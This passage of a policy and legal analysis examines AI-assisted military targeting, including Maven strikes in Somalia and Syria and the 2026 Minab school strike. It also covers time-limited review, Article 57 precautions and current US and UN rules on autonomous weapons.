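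The policy on strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one, even if no algorithm had been used.

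The rules changed before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. A fairer comparison would set only those months against the period after December 2017. Even then, it would be unclear which strikes used Maven, because the US military keeps that classified. Shabibi accepts that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes is nearly impossible.

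US Africa Command, which ran the campaign, counted far fewer victims than Airwars did. It acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). They were a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018, a few months after Maven's arrival. A Pentagon investigation found that the people involved in that strike had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023), but whether they used Maven is not public.

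In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to Manson's book, as Shabibi recounts it, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost his right arm, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

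Maven appears to have correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then had to judge who was inside and what they intended, during a raid in which an unrecognised attacker could have killed American troops. By finding objects that people overlook, computer vision can add decisions at the fast end of the continuum, where there is little time to decide and the threshold for firing is low. If the vehicle had carried fighters, the same detection might have made the troops safer.

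Manson also reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the military had recorded much of the video used to train the models.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Other reports give totals from just over 150 to at least 175. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who objected that only Iranian government sources had confirmed any number.

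The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed a football pitch and play markings, and the school had a website.

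This was apparently a deliberate target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said the compound had probably been on a list that American staff had built over decades. People would also have reviewed it in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry in March blamed a targeting mistake by US Central Command, which had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

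Planning lets a force choose an hour when few civilians are nearby, but this helps only if the planners know that civilians use the place. Staff who believed the building belonged to the Guards had no reason to avoid school hours.

A more detailed account appeared in September in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, speaking anonymously, described several failures:

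- An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This left less time to finalise the targets.
- Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists that had once taken hours.
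- Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from 10 people to 1, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.
- Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

The last of these is the clearest way AI might have contributed. By these accounts, people created the wrong record, and the software passed it on. But if reviewers believed that Maven would catch an outdated file, they had less reason to check it themselves. This would be a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because no alarm has sounded. The officials did not know why staff held this belief. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a feature that looks for reasons to disqualify a target.

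Some people speculated early on that the fault lay with Claude, an Anthropic language model that Maven uses to summarise documents. Albergotti argues instead that software might have prevented the strike, because computer vision can compare old and new satellite images and a simple internet search would have found the school. His sources did not know whether anyone had requested such a comparison. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's target selection process, whether or not it included AI.

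Everyone who has described the inquiry has a reason to favour a particular explanation. Former officers may prefer to blame old data, officials may prefer to blame staff cuts they opposed, and Palantir has contracts to protect. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven was therefore very likely involved at Minab, but it was also very likely involved in thousands of strikes that hit what planners intended.

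The Minab attack is strong evidence against a simple link between short decision time and error. The target was a building, and the file on it had been wrong for about nine years. Staff had one opportunity to correct it in 2019 and probably another in the two days before the attack. If nobody compared the file with recent images in those years, another week of the same routine would probably have changed little, while one person clearly told to check might have done so in less than an hour.

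The officials say time also mattered, because the order for a massive opening attack created urgency and shortened the final review, when someone could still have removed the school from the list. A mistake can survive for years because nobody is responsible for finding it, and then pass the final check because the people responsible have many other files to review.

No final official finding is public. In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab and in a second strike, at Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. In October, anonymous sources said the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the November elections at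 the earliest, while an official said the investigation was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Review time per target

Gaza and Minab both involved targets that reviewers could have studied for days. The limit was the number of people available to look at them, which a simple formula expresses:

review time per target = (reviewers × hours each works before the deadline) / targets

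Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work 10 hours before the next day's strikes, or 200 hours in total. With 50 targets, each target gets 4 hours of review. If software raises the number of targets to 500 and the staff stays the same, each gets 24 minutes.

The effect on errors depends on which checks reviewers no longer have time for. In this invented example, 2% of the files are outdated. Comparing a file with fresh images and public records takes an hour, and reviewers who do this catch 90% of the outdated files. Reviewers with only 24 minutes have to skip the comparison and catch 30%.

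| | 50 targets | 500 targets | 500 targets, with software that flags changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 24 minutes: 2 hours if flagged, 13 minutes if not |
| Outdated files | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated files that reviewers miss | 0.1 | 7 | About 3 |
| Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes | 0.2% | 1.4% | About 0.6% |

A tenfold rise in targets produces 70 times as many wrong strikes. The higher volume alone would produce ten times as many, and the weaker check accounts for the rest. If review time had fallen only from 4 hours to 2, there would still have been time for the full comparison, and the error rate would have stayed at 0.2%. Cuts to review time matter most when they leave too little time for an important check.

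In the last column, software compares images of every site and flags 50 files, including 8 of the 10 outdated ones. Reviewers spend half their hours on the flagged files and catch 90% of the outdated ones among them, but neither of the two that the software missed. This use of AI prevents more than half of the wrong strikes that the larger list would otherwise cause. It works only if someone has set the software to look for changes, and some of the staff at Central Command seem to have assumed that someone had.

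The headquarters could also sort its files by risk, so that reviewers spend less time on isolated military sites and more on anything near civilians. This is sensible, but the sorting would rely on the same records that the reviewers are supposed to test. A file that described the Minab school as a Guards facility might well have been marked for quick review.

The commander can restore the original 4 hours by spreading the 500 strikes over ten days. In Iran this might have been a serious military disadvantage, because officials said the aim was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But staff can check fixed sites long before a war begins. Twenty reviewers working 60 ten-hour days over three months could spend 12 hours on each of 1,000 files. They would then need only a short check for recent changes before the attack.

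The formula does not fit the fast end of the continuum, where an officer may face a single missile and a second officer would not give her more time before impact. More reviewers help when they can divide the work and the target will still be there when they finish.

### What remains hidden without logs

The US military may not always know which of its strikes used AI. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* recounts that in 2024 an American officer said publicly that her command had been using computer vision to find threats. Later that year the military accepted that one of its strikes had probably killed two civilians. When reporters asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

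Reporters can establish that someone died, and insiders can describe a routine, but neither can say how many of a system's recommendations reviewers rejected. That number is necessary to judge whether review is a real check, but it is not sufficient. A reviewer who approves 99 of 100 targets may be careless or may have received a very good list. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to know which recommendations were wrong and whether the reviewer rejected them.

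The United States has recently become less able to collect such data. Military Times reports that a Pentagon inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who testified alongside Mysyshyn, asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

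A useful log would record the age of the intelligence, the machine's recommendation and score, the threshold in force, how long the reviewer had the file open, what the reviewer changed, and what the strike hit. Because hard cases take longer to review, the best comparison would be between similar targets reviewed on quiet days and on busy days, when a longer queue leaves reviewers less time.

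## Law and policy on machine engagements when time is short

A record of how long reviewers spent on each target would help lawyers as well as researchers. The law of armed conflict requires whatever precautions are feasible in an attack. That depends partly on the time available, so the amount of checking required can vary between attacks.

### Feasible precautions

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the duty is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

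A headquarters with a week before it attacks a rocket lorry parked in a yard can compare the target file with new satellite images and watch the nearby houses for several nights. A platoon leader who meets the lorry round a bend can do neither. But if its crew has not noticed her, she can probably spend five seconds looking behind it with binoculars, and if she can, the law requires her to. An officer with 38 seconds to decide must still make a check that takes two seconds. On the USS Vincennes, reading the airliner's altitude from a console was such a check.

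Distinction and proportionality apply in full however little time there is. A platoon leader may not fire at people she knows to be civilians, or when she expects excessive civilian harm. Having little time limits what she can find out before she applies these rules.

Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They can do this only if someone can still see the target and stop the weapon. Once a drone has lost its link and is steering itself into a van, nobody can do either, so the pilot's checks before locking on matter more.

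### Self-defence by states, units and soldiers

A state's right of self-defence comes from Article 51 of the UN Charter and determines whether it may use force against another state at all. A unit's right is the commander's authority to protect a ship or platoon, which armed forces set out in their rules of engagement. A soldier's personal right comes mainly from national criminal law, much like that of a civilian attacked in the street. During an armed conflict, none of these rights suspends the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions, which was Belgium's concern about NATO's figure.

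After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence under Article 51. Even if that claim was right, it could not show that the crew had taken feasible precautions before firing at that aircraft. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

A machine has no life to defend, so it has no personal right of self-defence. When an automatic gun protects a crewed ship, its use depends on the commander's authority to protect the crew. An uncrewed patrol boat that fires on an approaching fishing boat is protecting only equipment. Outside armed conflict, such fire would be very hard to justify, because human rights law generally allows intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

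### Mistakes by people and machines

In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully destroying towns in northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops would soon pursue his retreating army. The judges assessed his decision by how the situation appeared to him at the time. Rendulic had far longer to decide than an air-defence crew does, so the rule against judging by hindsight is not limited to hurried decisions.

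Lawyers commonly ask whether a mistake was honest and reasonable. An officer who shoots down a friendly jet makes an honest mistake if she truly believed it was a missile. Her mistake is reasonable if a competent officer with the same information and time could have believed it too. An honest but careless mistake may breach the duty to take precautions without being a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake about the facts excludes criminal responsibility if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. Some other courts have held that recklessness is enough for the crime of unlawfully attacking civilians. The UN mission's finding that the failure at Minab went beyond negligence is therefore relevant to whether anyone committed a crime there.

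States may have less room for mistakes when they invoke Article 51. In 2003 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it, not just that it sincerely believed so.

These tests are hard to apply when a machine selects the target, because a machine has no beliefs that could be honest or reasonable. A court has to examine the people who programmed, deployed and operated it instead. In the Tornado case, programmers wrote the criteria for identifying missiles, commanders sent the battery out without its full communications equipment, and the crew trusted the machine's identification. Together these actions killed two people, though each person involved might have acted reasonably with the information they had.

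Suppose a commander activates a weapon that is right 98% of the time, and it attacks 500 targets. She can expect about ten wrong engagements, even though she does not believe any particular target is civilian. Human gunners also make predictable numbers of mistakes, but a court can ask a gunner why he fired at a particular vehicle. When the machine fires, the court can ask only whether it was reasonable for the commander to accept a 2% error rate in that place, and no treaty sets an acceptable rate.

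Lawyers also disagree about when verification has to be complete. Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which person or object the weapon will attack. Suppose an operator sends a weapon to search a valley for rocket launchers. Before launch she can study the valley, read the test results and decide that launchers of this type are lawful targets, but she cannot know which lorry the weapon will find. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after activation, because it concerns the actual object the weapon attacks. The proportionality assessment also remains incomplete until that object is identified.

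By Sari's account, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch and holds that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine. On that view, the operator could use the weapon only if she already had good reason to think that anything matching its target profile would be lawful to attack. Sari's own reading is more accurate about what the operator can know, but it leaves part of the verification to the last second, when often only the machine can act.

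### Whether chosen speed can excuse skipped checks

Precautions need only be practicable in the circumstances, which leaves open whether a shortage of time counts when the attacker created it.

One side argues that a shortage of time should not excuse skipped checks. Article 57 binds people who plan attacks as well as those who fire, and planners decide how many targets to strike in a day. In 2015 Geoffrey Corn, an American legal scholar whom Sari cites, described process itself as a precautionary measure. If so, an army that abandons its process to move faster has given up a precaution it could have kept. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further and argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because attackers have a duty to exercise discretion, which a machine cannot do for them. The ICRC has urged armed forces to preserve enough time for human judgement when they use AI in targeting.

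The United States is the most prominent state on the other side. In its 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, the White House claimed that AI can help protect American troops and enable precise operations that minimise civilian harm, but gave no evidence that faster decisions produce these benefits. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, has argued since 2013 that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful and that a ban could remove a means of reducing civilian harm. On this view, the legal test should be whether a commander's judgement was reasonable in the circumstances. A slower decision can also kill people, including civilians, for example if an officer waits too long to respond to a missile heading for a port.

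The second argument is strongest in close-in defence, where the attacker determines most of the time available. It is much weaker for a fixed target such as the Minab compound, which staff could have checked long before the war. To judge whether a shortage of time is a good excuse, it helps to ask what the force that fired would have lost by taking longer. It is a poor excuse if the only loss would have been a day's delay in bombing a warehouse, but a good one if the delay would have let an enemy launcher fire, provided that the crew made the checks they still had time for.

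Dynamic targeting is harder to judge because some of the time pressure is nobody's fault, as when the target may disappear, and some comes from the headquarters' own choice to have too few staff. It helps to settle approvals and identification standards in advance, as NATO does, and to make decisions earlier, as ISAF did in Afghanistan. A commander who has had months to prepare this way has less excuse for improvising when the target appears.

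### Limits set before activation

The ICRC has recommended limits on an autonomous weapon's types of target and on the area and duration of its use. People can apply these limits anywhere on the engagement continuum because they set them in advance, before time is short. The limits are especially useful in close-in defence, where nobody has time to approve each shot.

The value of a limit on duration is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, once every ten hours on average, and there are none when the operator launches the weapon. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

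1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance that the operator's original judgement has become outdated is about 10% after one hour and 45% after six. A one-hour limit therefore makes this much less likely, even though the weapon may spend just as little time on each target.

The best evidence for limits on target type comes from the Tornado accident, where narrower criteria for identifying missiles might have saved the aircraft. This is one case, and armed forces have not published trials comparing narrow and broad limits. A limit also depends on correct recognition, because an instruction to attack only missiles does not protect a jet that the software has classified as a missile.

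### Human approval and veto

Requiring a person to approve each engagement is practical in deliberate targeting and most dynamic targeting. It can also work in combat engagement and against a single incoming threat, but not against a barrage. Giving the person a veto instead takes less time, but the system then fires unless the person stops it.

The evidence for either measure is mixed. People chose to fire in most of the well-documented shoot-downs, but the helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped an attack once they saw women's clothing. A rule that requires only a click gives the person no information that the machine lacks.

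*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a hypothetical example. An intelligence officer sees that a system is 94% confident that a boat is hostile. She has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the other 6%, or whether the radio signal came from that boat. Her approval would appear in the log, but it would not show that she had verified anything.

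### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes a minimum delay of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. The delay would be the default for attacks on people and on platforms such as boats or vehicles. Commanders could waive it for operational reasons, and it would not cover systems that intercept incoming munitions. Rules of engagement could require longer delays, for example when many civilians are nearby.

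The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, people with less than about three seconds cannot build even a minimal understanding of the situation. Understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds, and additional time helps less after that. The group also cites research on identifying friendly and enemy forces, in which people did worse when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

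This evidence is weak support for a legal minimum decision time for weapons. A driver can see and understand the road, while an air-defence officer may need to ask someone else whether a jet is a friendly one returning to base. The research on position updates concerns old information, so it does not show that ten seconds is too long to think about current information. In the face-matching experiment, three extra seconds of viewing raised accuracy by less than two percentage points when participants had advice.

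ARI also says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, whereas the British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide. By the British account, the crew could have waited five seconds and still fired at the same wrong target. The known decision times for Iran Air 655 and Flight 752 were also longer than five seconds, as was the 20-second review that an Israeli officer described. The clearest published case in which a five-second minimum might have added time is the F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down automatically in 2003. But the system had classified that jet as a ballistic missile, so ARI's exception for incoming munitions might have applied.

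The main objection to the wait is that it lets an opponent act faster. ARI acknowledges that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems without one. The disadvantage varies greatly along the continuum. A missile at 900 metres per second travels 4.5 km in five seconds, and the wait would use up all the decision time in the earlier missile example. A drone at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time. A parked lorry does not move, so the wait makes almost no difference.

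A law that sets a minimum time for an operator to consider an engagement before approving it would also need to limit how many engagements one person can approve in that time. If the minimum is five seconds and twenty boats approach at once, counting five seconds for each boat in turn would make the last engagement wait 100 seconds. Using one five-second period for all twenty would give the operator a quarter of a second per boat.

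A five-second minimum for human approval could work for planned strikes, dynamic strikes and some combat engagements. It would rarely change planned or dynamic strikes, which normally take longer already. Its main use would be to stop future offensive systems from reducing human approval to an instant. For a strike on a building, requiring someone to compare the target file with a recent image would probably prevent more errors than any minimum measured in seconds.

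### Separate rules for stopping missiles

Many proposals treat defence against missiles more leniently than attacks on people. This leniency makes sense for some weapons at the fastest end of the continuum. ARI's examples include Trophy, a system on armoured vehicles that intercepts anti-tank rockets within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down artillery shells. No human could approve these shots in time, and few crewed objects move like an anti-tank rocket.

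The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts some human-supervised systems from its extra review by senior officials. The exemption covers systems that defend crewed bases and platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as the systems target equipment, not people. The 2023 version added systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Even exempt weapons need a legal review.

Aircraft and boats are equipment, but they carry people. A lenient rule based on the intended target would have applied to both Patriot shoot-downs in 2003, because the software classified the jets as missiles. A safer rule would depend on whether anything carrying people could meet the system's firing criteria where it is used. If so, the commander needs tighter limits on the system and better links to other sources of identification, even when the crew has too little time to approve each shot. The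 Patriot accidents support this, though they involved only one type of system in one war.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 version requires rigorous testing and appropriate human judgement but sets no minimum decision time.

President Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update it and requires annual reviews after that. In late September, Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on *The Washington Post*, still described the revision as under way, so the Pentagon had apparently missed its deadline.

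In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weakening the directive's safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian harm. He also suggested that adversaries might trigger an accident to make a host country close its bases to American forces. He was mainly concerned with the time for testing before a weapon enters service. Engineers cannot make up that time once an operator has only seconds to act.

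Other American policies favour greater speed. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon wrote that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

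In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapons, and sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of the weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department said the memorandum did not change the rules for using them in operations. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

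Congress may set firmer requirements. In June, a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to allow supervision, intervention and manual control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A separate repository would hold records of failures and near misses. These records could supply some of the evidence that accident investigations leave out, especially on cases in which a person stopped a wrong engagement. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

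The bill was not yet law in mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported that the House had passed its own version of the wider defence bill and that the Senate had not taken up the committee's text. Staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills will expire unless Congress enacts a final version before 3 January 2027.

### The ICRC and the UN talks

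The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants similar bans, including one on systems that humans cannot meaningfully control. A ban on targeting people would apply across the whole continuum, while a requirement for predictability would matter most where nobody has time to correct the machine.

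States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the final day of an expert meeting pressing for changes to the draft text. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*, describes the removal of requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably". The delegates also secured the removal of a requirement that a human verify a target identified by AI before a strike, though states remain bound by the existing duty to take feasible precautions.

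The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations but did not win consensus.

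The states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, where 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. The experts could restore the requirement for human verification by 2028, but the United States or Russia could block it again under the consensus rule.
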